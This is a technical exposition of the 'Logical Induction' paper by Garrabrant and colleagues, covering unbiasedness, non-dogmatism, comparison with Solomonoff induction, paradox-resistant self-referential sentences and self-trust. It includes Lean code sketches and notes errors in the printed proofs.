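Garrabrant and colleagues show that a sensible reasoner can fail the calibration test. Their example is a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in cluster k is equivalent to the claim that the digit of pi at position Ack(k, k) is even. For large k, the reasoner gets through the whole cluster long before it could compute the digit, so without a shortcut it should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next cluster is false,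 at most 10% of the first 11,111 are true. The reasoner looks well calibrated only when the frequency of true sentences crosses 50%.

Their theorem, recurring unbiasedness, allows for such swings. It concerns an efficiently computable list of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., meaning that the theory proves or refutes each one. Let pₙ be the price of φₙ on day n, and let vₙ be 1 if φₙ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A divergent weighting is a sequence of numbers w₁, w₂, w₃, ... between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. Weights of 0 and 1 select an infinite part of the list, and fractions are also possible. The weights must be values of expressible features that an efficient program can write, so they may depend continuously on the prices. The bias after n days is

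Bₙ = (w₁(p₁ − v₁) + ... + wₙ(pₙ − vₙ)) / (w₁ + ... + wₙ).

The theorem implies that 0 is a limit point of this sequence, meaning that for every ε > 0, Bₙ is within ε of 0 on infinitely many days. If the bias converges, it therefore converges to 0. For the clusters, where every price is 50 cents and every weight is 1, the bias passes close to 0 each time it swings between about −0.4 and 0.4.

Calibration follows if the weights are positive only when the price is between, say, 79 and 81 cents. If the frequency of truth among those sentences converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. A reasoner can easily fake calibration alone by pricing some obvious truths at 80 cents to raise the frequency of truth, but unbiasedness is harder to fake because another weighting can select just those truths.

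To prove the theorem, suppose that from some day N on the bias is below −2ε, so the prices are too low on average. For each k ≥ N, trader k starts on day k and buys δwₙ shares of φₙ each day, where δ = ε/(k + 1), reducing its last order so that it buys one share in total. If the last order is on day m, the weights up to day m add up to at least 1/δ, so buying δwₙ shares every day from day 1 to day m would have gained more than 2ε. Trader k missed the first k − 1 days and reduced one order, which lowers its gain by at most kδ < ε. It therefore gains more than ε on its one share, whatever k is. This contradicts the lemma on returns, which implies that the total number of shares each such trader buys must tend to 0.

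Traders who sell rule out a bias that stays above 2ε. The change in the bias from each new sentence shrinks to 0, so the bias can't keep jumping over the interval from −ε to ε. In Lean, this last step would be a short lemma about Mathlib's general notion of a cluster point.

The printed proof mistakenly gives the trader's total purchases as the larger, rather than the smaller, of 1 and what the total would be without a limit. It also has a small gap for combinations of sentences, where it assumes that the trader stops after its first reduced order, although some of its allowance may be left. The remaining purchases can lose at most another δ, so the trader still gains more than ε.

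### Why the stronger form needs feedback

The bias converges to 0 if the reasoner can learn how each selected sentence turned out before pricing the next. Formally, the weighting must be 0 except on days f(1) < f(2) < f(3) < ..., and some program must settle φ_f(i) in a number of steps proportional to f(i + 1). A selection from the clusters qualifies if it is sparse enough that each digit can be computed before the next selected sentence is priced.

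The earlier traders are not enough here because the bias might fall below −3ε infinitely often but rise in between, and a trader that bought the same amount each time could lose without limit during the rises. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use a trader that stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth, as in the Kelly betting system. It starts with $1. On day f(i) it buys ε · wealth · w shares of φ_f(i), where w is that day's weight, and it sells them on day f(i + 1). By then an efficient program can determine whether the sentence is true, so the version of provability induction for combinations implies that the price is close to 0 or 1.

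Suppose ε = 0.1, every weight is 1 and every price is 50 cents. A true sentence multiplies the trader's wealth by 1.05 and a false one by 0.95. If 60 of the first 100 sentences are true, the trader has

1.05⁶⁰ · 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ $2.40,

whatever their order. After 1,000 sentences at the same rate, it has about $6,350.

For the general case, the proof takes logarithms and uses log(1 + x) ≥ x − x², which holds when x is between −1/2 and 1/2. If s is the sum of the weights so far and B the bias, then for some constant C

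log(wealth) ≥ ε · s · (−B − 2ε) − C.

Whenever B is below −3ε, the right-hand side is at least ε²s − C. Since s grows without limit, the trader's wealth on those days does too, regardless of what happens between them. The trader never loses more than its initial dollar.

The version for combinations has the wrong time limit. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, the trader bets on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The theorem for single sentences requires an answer about φ₈ by about day 16, when the trader sells. The general version allows f(n + 1) steps for the nth combination, so the answer about the eighth can come as late as day 512, though the proof needs the earlier deadline. The paper calls the single-sentence theorem a special case of the general one, but a proof assistant would reject this because the hypotheses differ.

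This theorem's assumptions about the sentences include a running time, so even stating it requires a definition of running time. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) points out that Mathlib defines no complexity classes or resource-bounded reductions.

### Digits that look random

Nobody can call the digits of pi random without saying who is trying to predict them. A list of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a class of weightings, if the weighted frequency of truth converges to p for every weighting in the class. In Lean, the class can be an argument of the definition:

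```lean
def Pseudorandom (tests : Set (ℕ → ℝ)) (v : ℕ → ℝ)
    (p : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ w ∈ tests, Filter.Tendsto
    (fun n => (∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, w i * v i) /
      (∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, w i))
    Filter.atTop (nhds p)
```

The theorem uses the class of all divergent weightings that an efficient program can write in terms of the market's prices. If an efficiently computable list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … is pseudorandom with frequency p relative to this class, the price of φₙ on day n tends to p.

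The proof reuses the trader from provability induction, which never holds more than one share in total in sentences not known to be settled. It now buys when the price is clearly below p. The numbers of shares it buys each day form a divergent weighting, so this weighting is one of the tests. A fraction p of its shares must therefore pay out in the long run. If p is 10% and the trader pays at most 6 cents a share, 1,000 shares cost at most $60 and bring in about $100. Unsettled shares can reduce the payout by at most $1.

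The paper's abstract describes a probability of about 10% for "the nth digit of pi is a 7". If n is also the day number, the theorem does not apply, because a program can calculate the nth digit of pi in polynomial time. An efficient test can therefore give a sentence weight 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise, which selects only true sentences. The price on day n approaches 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. For the price to be near 10%, the digit's position must be much larger than the day number, as in the earlier example of position Ack(n, n).

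Even then, the result assumes that no efficient test, including those that use the market's prices, can select digits among which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove this assumption. If the test weights all the positions equally, the assumption already means that a tenth of the digits at these positions are 7s.

A machine-checked example could avoid the assumption by constructing a suitable sequence of bits. A program can list all the tests, since each has a time limit, and can use the market's program to calculate their weights. Each test has imaginary gamblers who bet small fractions of their wealth that the frequency of 1s is above p, or below it. Later gamblers start with less money, so that their total wealth is finite. At odds that are fair for probability p, this total can't increase both after a 0 and after a 1, so the program can always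 choose a bit that doesn't increase it. No gambler's wealth then grows without limit, so the frequency under every test converges to p. The market also prices sentences about this program's output, so the program has to refer to its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, which is in Mathlib, allows this.

The clusters are not pseudorandom, because their frequency of truth never converges. A more general theorem covers them by using only patient weightings as tests. A weighting is patient for a delay f if its total weight from day n to day f(n) never exceeds some constant, which is the same for every n. If the delay is long enough to compute each cluster's digit, a patient weighting can put only limited weight on any cluster, even one with a billion sentences. The trader in the theorem's proof treats a purchase on day i as open until at least day f(i). If the digits are as unpredictable as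 they look, the price of each sentence approaches 50%.

### Undecided sentences

If the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, the limiting price of φ is strictly between 0 and 1. To see why the price can't approach 0, suppose it is 1/n on day n. A trader can buy one share when the price first falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another when it falls below 1/8, and so on. By day 1,025 it has ten shares, for which it has paid less than $1 in total. Since the theory never refutes φ, on every day there is a plausible world in which φ is true and all the shares pay out. The trader's net worth in such worlds grows without limit, while its losses never reach $1. Buying a share every day wouldn't work, because the trader would spend 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, and it could lose all of that. A similar argument, with a trader who sells shares, shows that the price can't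 approach 1.

This theorem, called non-dogmatism, applies only to the limit. If someone sets every price to 0 on day 23, the market is still a logical inductor. If a trader could exploit the altered market, replacing the altered prices in its formulas with constants would produce a trader that exploits the original.

An infinite set of axioms requires a stronger result. If each axiom of set theory had a probability of 50%, independently of the others, the probability that all of them hold would be 0. Uniform non-dogmatism says that if a program can list a set of sentences consistent with the theory, the limiting probability of the conjunction of the first n sentences stays above some fixed ε > 0, however large n is. In the proof, trader k buys at most k + 1 shares of such conjunctions, each for less than 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it risks at most $1 and could gain k dollars.

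No efficient program can run such a family of traders against a logical inductor. Otherwise, a single trader could combine them by giving trader number j · 2ʲ a weight of 2⁻ʲ for each j. The weights add up to 1, so the combined trader would risk at most $1. But trader number j · 2ʲ could contribute j dollars after weighting, so the combined trader could gain at least j − 1 dollars for every j.

Garrabrant and colleagues also relate the limiting price of a sentence to the length of its shortest description. Take a universal machine that reads its program bit by bit and has no end marker, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. The prefix complexity κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs φ. For some constant C > 0,

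P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ,

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ.

Here trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) on each, and by the Kraft inequality these amounts add up to at most $1. No program can compute κ, so the trader uses lower estimates of 2^(−κ(φ)), which improve as more programs are run for longer. The appendix derives ordinary non-dogmatism from these bounds "since κ(φ) > 0", but the argument needs κ(φ) to be finite.

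### Why no program can compute a deadline

Non-dogmatism completes the earlier argument that convergence has no computable deadline. Suppose the theory is consistent and can represent computable functions, and let f(φ, ε) be a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Alongside the search for a proof of φ, the argument needs a search for positive whole numbers b and n with

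n > f(φ, 1/b) and Pₙ(φ) ≤ 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the definition of f rules such numbers out. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price L is below 1. For any b with 1/b less than 1 − L, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, so such numbers exist. A computable f would therefore let a program decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible for such a theory.

Mathlib has two of the necessary results. The first is that a property is decidable if programs can list both the things that have it and the things that lack it. The second is that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Connecting halting to provability is simple for Peano arithmetic, which proves "program M halts" exactly when M halts. Other consistent theories may prove that a program halts when it doesn't, so the general case needs a further argument about what such theories can represent.

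### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's ideal predictor assigns probabilities to strings of bits. It uses a semimeasure, which *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) defines as a function μ with μ(empty string) ≤ 1 and

μ(x) ≥ μ(x0) + μ(x1)

for every string x. A probability distribution would require equality. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below with increasing values. It is universal if it is itself lower semicomputable and dominates every other such semimeasure, meaning that it is at least a positive constant times the other for all strings. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) proves that a universal one exists.

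*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines M(x) as the probability that the output of a universal machine begins with x, where the machine reads random bits and can only add to its output. The machine may write x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Using another universal machine would change M by at most a constant factor, but *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that simplicity is still relative to a chosen way of measuring description length.

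To compare M with a market, add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, ... that the theory's axioms do not mention. The string 011 then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for some constant C > 0 and every string x,

P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x).

This is stronger than the bound from prefix complexity. Suppose a 20-bit program prints 1s forever. Then M gives every string of 1s a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰. The prefix-complexity bound tends to 0, because the length of the shortest program that prints exactly n 1s and stops grows without limit as n does. The market's limiting probability for n 1s therefore stays above a positive constant. Since this probability can only fall as n increases, the probability of another 1 after n of them tends to 1.

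In the proof, trader k buys a string's sentence when its price is below about M(x)/(2(k + 1)), and spends at most $1. If the theorem were false, the average payout of trader k's shares, calculated with M, would eventually reach k + 1 dollars. The shares would then pay at least that much on some sequence of bits, and every sequence occurs in some plausible world. The traders would again form a family that cannot exist.

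An average can't exceed the largest value, but M is not a probability distribution, so Lean would need a proof of this step. A user could work backwards from the longest strings bought. Let c be the number of shares held for a string x, and let v0 and v1 be the most that the shares for x0, x1 and their extensions can pay. One step is:

```lean
theorem payout_step (m m0 m1 c v0 v1 : ℝ)
    (h : m0 + m1 ≤ m) (h0 : 0 ≤ m0) (h1 : 0 ≤ m1)
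    (hv : 0 ≤ max v0 v1) :
    m * c + (m0 * v0 + m1 * v1) ≤ m * (c + max v0 v1) := by
  nlinarith [mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (le_max_left v0 v1) h0,
    mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (le_max_right v0 v1) h1,
    mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right h hv]
```

The hypothesis h is the inequality that defines a semimeasure. Repeating the step back to the empty string gives the result.

M does not dominate the market in return. A counterexample is the set of sequences in which bₙ is false if program n outputs 0, true if it outputs 1, and unrestricted otherwise. A program can list these requirements, so by uniform non-dogmatism the market's limiting prices give the set positive probability. M gives it probability 0. Otherwise a program could approximate M from below and use the likelier value of each bit to separate the programs that output 0 from those that output 1, which no program can do for every n. This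 argument doesn't apply to the market because its limiting prices can't be approximated from below.

Researchers have already formalized parts of this theory in several proof assistants. *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) includes an Isabelle proof of the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, which constructs codes with prescribed lengths. Catt and Norrish's *On the formalisation of Kolmogorov complexity* uses HOL4 to prove the Kraft inequality and that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description. Lauermann's *coq-kolmogorov-complexity* formalizes Kolmogorov complexity in Coq, and Trucchi, Kirst and Forster aim to formalize the prefix-free version in Rocq in *Exploring randomness computably*.

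Alexey Milovanov's library is probably the most useful one for a Lean project. It covered only basic results about ordinary description length when Milovanov (2026) announced it in February in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*. According to *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, it now includes prefix complexity, algorithmic probability and Solomonoff induction. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) lists a release from 15 November. An earlier description, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, mentions lemmas on mixtures and domination of semimeasures but notes that this part was still under active development.

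A user would have to adapt these results. The library's lower approximations have no time limit, so on day n a trader would have to run them for n steps and use the best value so far. The user would also have to choose the right kind of semimeasure. The bound from prefix complexity needs a semimeasure on whole numbers, while the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor needs one on the tree of binary strings. The library's main textbook, *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, treats the two kinds separately.

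### Adding an axiom

Suppose a reasoner adopts a new axiom ψ, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent". The obvious way to revise her probabilities is to divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. But early prices need not be coherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the result is 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set the conditional price to 1 unless "φ and ψ" costs less than ψ:

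```lean
def condPrice (both given : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  if both < given then both / given else 1
```

This also gives 1 when both prices are 0. Lean's ordinary division would give 0.

"Logical Induction" proves that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added, so all the other theorems apply to them. The proof converts any trader who exploits the conditional prices into one who exploits the original market. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 40 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 75 cents. When the first trader buys a share of φ, the new trader buys a share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and covers the cost by selling 0.75 shares of ψ, also for 30 cents.

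| ψ | φ | Share of "φ and ψ" | 0.75 shares of ψ sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $1 | −$0.75 | $0.25 |
| True | False | $0 | −$0.75 | −$0.75 |
| False | Either | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The new trader's total gain or loss equals the first trader's from buying φ at 75 cents if ψ is true, and is zero if ψ is false.

The theorem also covers an efficiently computable list of axioms, with the prices on day n conditional on ψₙ, the conjunction of the first n axioms. Conditioning in this way can turn a logical inductor for pure logic into one for Peano arithmetic. The new trader has to divide by the price of ψₙ, which might be very small. If the axioms are consistent with the theory, uniform non-dogmatism keeps the limiting prices of the ψₙ above some ε > 0, and preemptive learning keeps the price of ψₙ on day n above ε on all but finitely many days. Changing the market on those days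 does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. The trader can then divide by max(ε, price of ψₙ), which expressible features allow. A formalization would therefore have to prove these three results first.

Capping conditional prices at 1 causes another difficulty. When "φ and ψₙ" costs more than ψₙ, the first trader pays $1 for a share of φ, but the new trader would pay more. The new trader therefore reduces its purchases to zero as the ratio of the two prices rises slightly above 1. It misses no profit, because a share bought for $1 can't make a profit. The reduction has to be continuous, which may cost the new trader up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or up to $1 in total.

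Finally, some worlds satisfy the early axioms but not a later one. Until that axiom is added, such a world is also plausible for the first trader, whose losses are bounded, and from then on the new trader's orders are worth nothing there. The stated goal of the printed proof is to show that the new trader's net worth is "unbounded below", but it has to show that it is bounded below. The proof also replaces each price in the first trader's formulas with the larger of 1 and the ratio. That would make every price at least $1, so a formal version has to use the smaller of the two.

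## Sentences about the market's own prices

A market is a program that takes a day and a sentence and returns a price. A theory that can represent computable functions can therefore express claims about the market's prices, such as "φ costs less than 80 cents on day 50". The reasoner has to price these claims too, including some that are true only if the reasoner gives them a low price.

### How arithmetic describes a program

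Garrabrant and colleagues say that a theory represents a computable function f if it has a formula γ(x, v) for which

f(n) = y if and only if the theory proves "for every v, γ(n, v) if and only if v = y".

To apply this to a market, we give every sentence and every rational number a whole number as its code. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ, and Price(n, s, v) for the formula that represents the market's program: v is the price on day n of the sentence with code s. The claim that φ costs less than 80 cents on day n is then

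for every v, if Price(n, ⌜φ⌝, v), then v < 0.8.

A sentence stating that a particular price on day n is 75 cents can be written without running the market's program. If the price is 75 cents, the theory proves the sentence, but the proof has to reproduce the whole calculation, so the deductive process may not list the sentence until long after day n.

The market can price sentences about its own prices without circularity, because the deductive process lists theorems of arithmetic and doesn't need to refer to the market. Once someone has written the market's program, the sentences that describe it are ordinary sentences of arithmetic, which the market already prices.

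The paper's notation section contains an error that matters for such sentences. It says that a formula X defines a unique value if the theory proves that there is an x such that every y satisfying X equals x. A formula that no number satisfies, such as "v ≠ v", meets this definition. The theory then proves both "X < 0.8" and "X > 0.8", since each is a claim about every v that satisfies X, and there are none. A later definition in the paper also requires that some value exists, and a Lean version should use that one throughout.

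### A sentence about its own price

The diagonal lemma, which goes back to Gödel, produces sentences that refer to themselves. For every formula θ(x), there is a sentence χ such that the theory proves

χ if and only if θ(⌜χ⌝).

For the proof, let sub(a) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number a into the formula with code a. A program can calculate sub, so the theory represents it. Let β(x) be the formula "θ(sub(x))", let b be its code, and let χ be β(b). Then χ is what we get by putting b into the formula with code b, so sub(b) = ⌜χ⌝. The theory proves this equation, and therefore proves that χ and θ(⌜χ⌝) are equivalent.

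If θ(x) is "the sentence with code x has a price below p on day n", the resulting sentence χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p.

Traders must also be able to write χₙ in polynomial time, which depends on the theory's notation for numbers. Suppose the only way to write a number is 1 + 1 + ... + 1. The formula θ for day n then has more than n symbols, so with the usual codings b is at least about 2ⁿ, and χₙ contains b written out as a sum of that many 1s. Applying the lemma once, to a formula with a second variable for the day, avoids this. The code b is then the same number every day, and χₙ grows only with the length of the numeral for n. "Logical Induction" says that the sequence is efficiently computable and cites the diagonal lemma, but the one-variable lemma alone does not guarantee efficient computability.

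### Why the price approaches 80 cents

Take p = 0.8. Whatever χₙ costs, one side of the trade makes money.

| Price on day n | χₙ | Gain from buying a share | Gain from selling a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | True | $0.30 | −$0.30 |
| $0.79 | True | $0.21 | −$0.21 |
| $0.80 | False | −$0.80 | $0.80 |
| $0.90 | False | −$0.90 | $0.90 |

If the price stayed at 70 cents, traders could exploit the market by buying every day, and if it stayed at 90 cents, they could do so by selling. This leaves only prices very close to 80 cents. As in the earlier example with a threshold of 50 cents, a trader who switched from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents would still profit, but the continuity requirement forbids such an order.

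χₙ causes no contradiction, unlike the classical liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value. The price of χₙ on day n is always a definite number, and that number determines whether χₙ is true or false.

The market must also avoid being predictable about which side of 80 cents the price falls on. Suppose a trader buys one share every day for 100 days, always at about 80 cents. If the price is just under 80 cents on 90 days, the trader gains 90 × $0.20 − 10 × $0.80 = $10. If it is just under 80 cents on only 80 days, the trader breaks even. By recurring unbiasedness, the frequency of true sentences among χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, ... comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

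Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you grew confident in the claim, it would be false, and if you grew doubtful, it would be true, so your probability moves towards 80%.

Their theorem, paradox resistance, is that for any rational p between 0 and 1,

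Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The proof uses provability induction for combinations of sentences, in the version where the numbers of shares may be expressible features. Let

Iₙ = Ind_{1/n}(Pₙ(χₙ) < p),

and consider the combination Iₙ · (1 − χₙ). It is worth 0 in every world consistent with the theory. If the price is p or more, Iₙ is 0. If the price is below p, the theory proves χₙ, so 1 − χₙ is worth 0. The market's own valuation of the combination, Iₙ · (1 − Pₙ(χₙ)), must therefore tend to 0. But if the price were below p − ε on infinitely many days, then on all the later ones Iₙ would be 1 and the valuation would be more than 1 − p. The same argument with Ind_{1/n}(Pₙ(χₙ) > p) · χₙ shows that the price can't stay above p + ε on infinitely many days.

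The day's part of this argument is easy to check in Lean:

```lean
theorem order_worthless (price p δ truth : ℚ) (hδ : 0 < δ)
    (h : price < p → truth = 1) :
    max 0 (min 1 ((p - price) / δ)) * (1 - truth) = 0 := by
  by_cases hp : price < p
  · simp [h hp]
  · have h1 : (p - price) / δ ≤ 0 :=
      div_nonpos_of_nonpos_of_nonneg (by linarith) hδ.le
    have h2 : min 1 ((p - price) / δ) ≤ 0 :=
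      le_trans (min_le_right _ _) h1
    rw [max_eq_left h2, zero_mul]
```

The variable "truth" is the truth value of χₙ in a consistent world.

The proof establishes a stronger result than the theorem states. If 1/n is replaced by 10⁻ⁿ, which a program can write in about n steps, the product Iₙ · (1 − Pₙ(χₙ)) still tends to 0. Its second factor is more than 1 − p whenever the price is below p, so Iₙ tends to 0. Once Iₙ is less than 1, the price can't be 10⁻ⁿ or more below p. The same bound holds above p. From some day on, then, the price of χₙ on day n is within 10⁻ⁿ of 80 cents, and even a trader who can tell prices apart that finely can't profit.

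### Expected values

To describe beliefs about beliefs, we need expected values as well as probabilities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula X with one free variable, where the theory proves that exactly one number satisfies X. The paper works with variables whose value provably lies between 0 and 1. Examples include "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise", the output of a long computation, and the price of φ on day 1,000.

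The expected value of X on day n is the average of n prices:

𝔼ₙ(X) = (1/n) · (Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + ... + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")).

Suppose the reasoner is sure that X is either 0.2 or 0.9 and gives each a probability of 50%. On day 10, "X > 0" and "X > 0.1" cost $1, the seven sentences from "X > 0.2" to "X > 0.8" cost 50 cents each, and "X > 0.9" costs nothing. The ten prices average 5.5/10 = 0.55, the correct mean.

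```lean
def expect (priceAbove : ℚ → ℚ) (n : ℕ) : ℚ :=
  (∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, priceAbove ((i : ℚ) / n)) / n
```

An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1, even when early prices are incoherent. The more obvious definition of expected value, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, can then exceed 1. For example, if the reasoner gave 90% to each of the four equal intervals between 0 and 1, and we used each interval's lower end as its value, the expected value would be 0.9 × (0 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4) = 1.35.

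The value of X in a consistent world also needs a careful definition. Let k be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and let X be 1/k, or 0 if there is no such proof. In some worlds consistent with Peano arithmetic, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true, so X is positive but smaller than every positive fraction one can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues define the value of X in a world as the least upper bound of the numbers x for which "X ≥ x" is true in that world, which is 0 here. Their definition lets x be any real number, but a sentence can contain only numbers with a finite description, so a Lean version would use rational numbers.

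For each variable X, the expected value 𝔼ₙ(X) converges as n grows. If the theory proves that Zₙ = aₙXₙ + bₙYₙ, the expected values on day n satisfy the same equation with an error that tends to 0. If a variable is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, its expected value on day n approaches the price of φₙ.

Most of the proofs treat 𝔼ₙ(X) as the price of a combination, 1/n of a share in each of n sentences, one for each threshold, and apply an earlier theorem. They need one new lemma because the number of thresholds changes from day to day. On day m, the reasoner could evaluate Xₙ with n thresholds or with m, and in any consistent world the two results differ by at most 2/n. The lemma has to show that the market's prices satisfy this bound for all n up to m together, but the earlier theorem handles only one combination a day. The proof therefore merges each day's comparisons into a single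 combination that puts its weight on those the market seems to misprice.

Lean would catch several slips in this part of the paper:

- The limiting expected value is declared as a function on sentences, although its inputs are variables.
- A bound on errors multiplies by coefficients where it should use their absolute values, since coefficients can be negative.
- In the two theorems on unbiasedness, a condition has ended up in the wrong place. The first mentions a function f that the statement never introduces. The second, which assumes feedback, lacks the condition that the weights are 0 except on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on.

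Without that last condition, the second theorem would apply to the clusters of digits described earlier, whose bias keeps swinging. Lean would reject the first statement immediately but accept the second as well-formed, and the mistake would surface only when someone tried to prove the claim.

### Present and future beliefs

Suppose φₙ costs 75 cents on day n, where n is large. By the introspection theorem, the sentence "φₙ costs between 70 and 80 cents on day n" has a price close to $1 that day. If φₙ costs 85 cents instead, the sentence has a price close to $0. In general, take bounds aₙ and bₙ and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. If the price Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" on day n tends to $1. If it is outside by more than δₙ, the price of that sentence tends to $0.

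There is no guarantee when a price is within δₙ of a bound, and χₙ is an example of why. χₙ is equivalent to the sentence "χₙ costs less than 80 cents on day n", so the price of that sentence tends to 80 cents rather than to $0 or $1. The reasoner has an accurate estimate of the price of χₙ but can't determine which side of 80 cents it is on.

The proof is almost the same as for paradox resistance, with a soft test for whether the price is inside the bounds. The bounds may depend on market prices. For instance, aₙ could be half of yesterday's price of some sentence. An efficient trader may not have time to calculate that number, so the sentence stating the bounds has to contain the formula for aₙ rather than its value.

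The same method shows that the expected value on day n of "the price of φₙ on day n" approaches the price itself, and that 𝔼ₙ(Xₙ) approaches 𝔼ₙ("𝔼ₙ(Xₙ)").

The next theorem concerns later days. Let f be a delay of the kind described earlier, so that f(n) is later than n and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). Then

𝔼ₙ(Xₙ) − 𝔼ₙ("𝔼_f(n)(Xₙ)") → 0.

The reasoner's current estimate equals what she expects to estimate later, so she never settles into a low estimate that she expects to raise tomorrow.

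To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues first use the result about present beliefs to show that the two quantities have nearly the same expected value on day f(n). Preemptive learning then implies that the expected values also nearly agree on day n, since a trader could profit from a gap that kept appearing on day n and closing by day f(n). The proof must also distinguish the number f(n) from the program for f with input n. If f(n) = 2^(2ⁿ), the number has 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits, so on day n a trader can write only the program.

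The first step has a gap. The proof makes a list whose mth entry is Xₙ if m = f(n), but f can send several days to the same later day. If f(n) is the first power of 2 greater than n, days 4, 5, 6 and 7 are all deferred to day 8, and the eighth entry can't be four different variables. Requiring f to be strictly increasing, as the paper does in its theorem on feedback, would avoid this but restrict the theorem. To keep the full theorem, one could merge the variables deferred to each day into one weighted combination, as in the lemma about thresholds.

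Self-trust is a stronger property. Roughly, if the reasoner asks how likely φₙ is, given that she will later consider it more than 95% likely, her answer should be at least 95%, even if she considers φₙ unlikely now. Let

S = Ind_{δₙ}(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ),

a soft test of whether the later price is above pₙ. The theorem is that

𝔼ₙ("φₙ · S") ≥ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ("S") − (an error that tends to 0),

where φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Dividing by 𝔼ₙ("S") gives the informal version. This is useful only if 𝔼ₙ("S") doesn't itself tend to 0, since otherwise the error could be larger than everything else in the inequality.

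With a sharp test in place of S, the theorem would be false. Let φₙ be true exactly when its price on day 2n is below 50 cents. By paradox resistance, that price approaches 50 cents. The reasoner can anticipate this, so on day n she gives φₙ a probability of about 50%, and also gives about 50% to "the price of φₙ on day 2n is at least 50 cents", which is equivalent to "not φₙ". Sharp self-trust would require

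Pₙ("φₙ, and its price on day 2n is at least 50 cents") ≥ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

up to a vanishing error. But the theory refutes the sentence on the left, so its price tends to 0. If the reasoner learned that she would later give φₙ at least 50%, she should conclude that φₙ is false, and that her later self was wrong about it.

The soft test avoids this conflict. The price on day 2n is so close to 50 cents that a soft test for "more than 50 cents" gives almost 0, so both sides of the inequality approach 0. A soft test for "more than 49 cents" gives 1 once n is large, and the theorem requires a present probability of at least about 49%, which the reasoner's 50% satisfies. The reasoner trusts its later beliefs except where that would require knowing a paradoxical price exactly.

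### Consistency and halting

Two earlier examples of provability induction hold for any computable function f. By day n, the reasoner learns to doubt that its own theory has a proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. It also learns to doubt that the nth machine on a list of machines that never halt will stop within f(n) steps. Provability induction also gives the first three results in this table, where each list is efficiently computable.

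| Sentence priced on day n by a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic | Limit of the price |
|---|---|
| ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols (if ZFC is consistent) | 1 |
| The nth theory on a list of inconsistent theories is consistent | 0 |
| The nth machine on a list of machines that provably never halt does halt | 0 |
| Peano arithmetic is consistent | Strictly between 0 and 1 |

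Garrabrant and colleagues concede that trusting Peano arithmetic and ZFC up to a given length of proof is unimpressive on its own, since a program that trusts every theory until someone finds a contradiction would do the same. A logical inductor also learns to distrust the nth theory on a list of inconsistent theories by day n, even if that theory's shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

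The last row is different because Peano arithmetic can't rule out contradictions of every length at once, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The limiting price therefore stays below $1, by non-dogmatism. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic never becomes permanently certain that arithmetic is consistent, although it becomes nearly certain that there is no contradiction of any length named in advance.

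The results about machines don't solve the halting problem either. They apply to lists on which every machine behaves in the same way. If a list mixes machines that halt with machines that don't, the results don't guarantee that the reasoner can separate them in time. They also don't guarantee anything about one particular machine by a particular day. If a machine never halts but the theory can't prove this, the reasoner's probability that it eventually halts stays above 0 forever.

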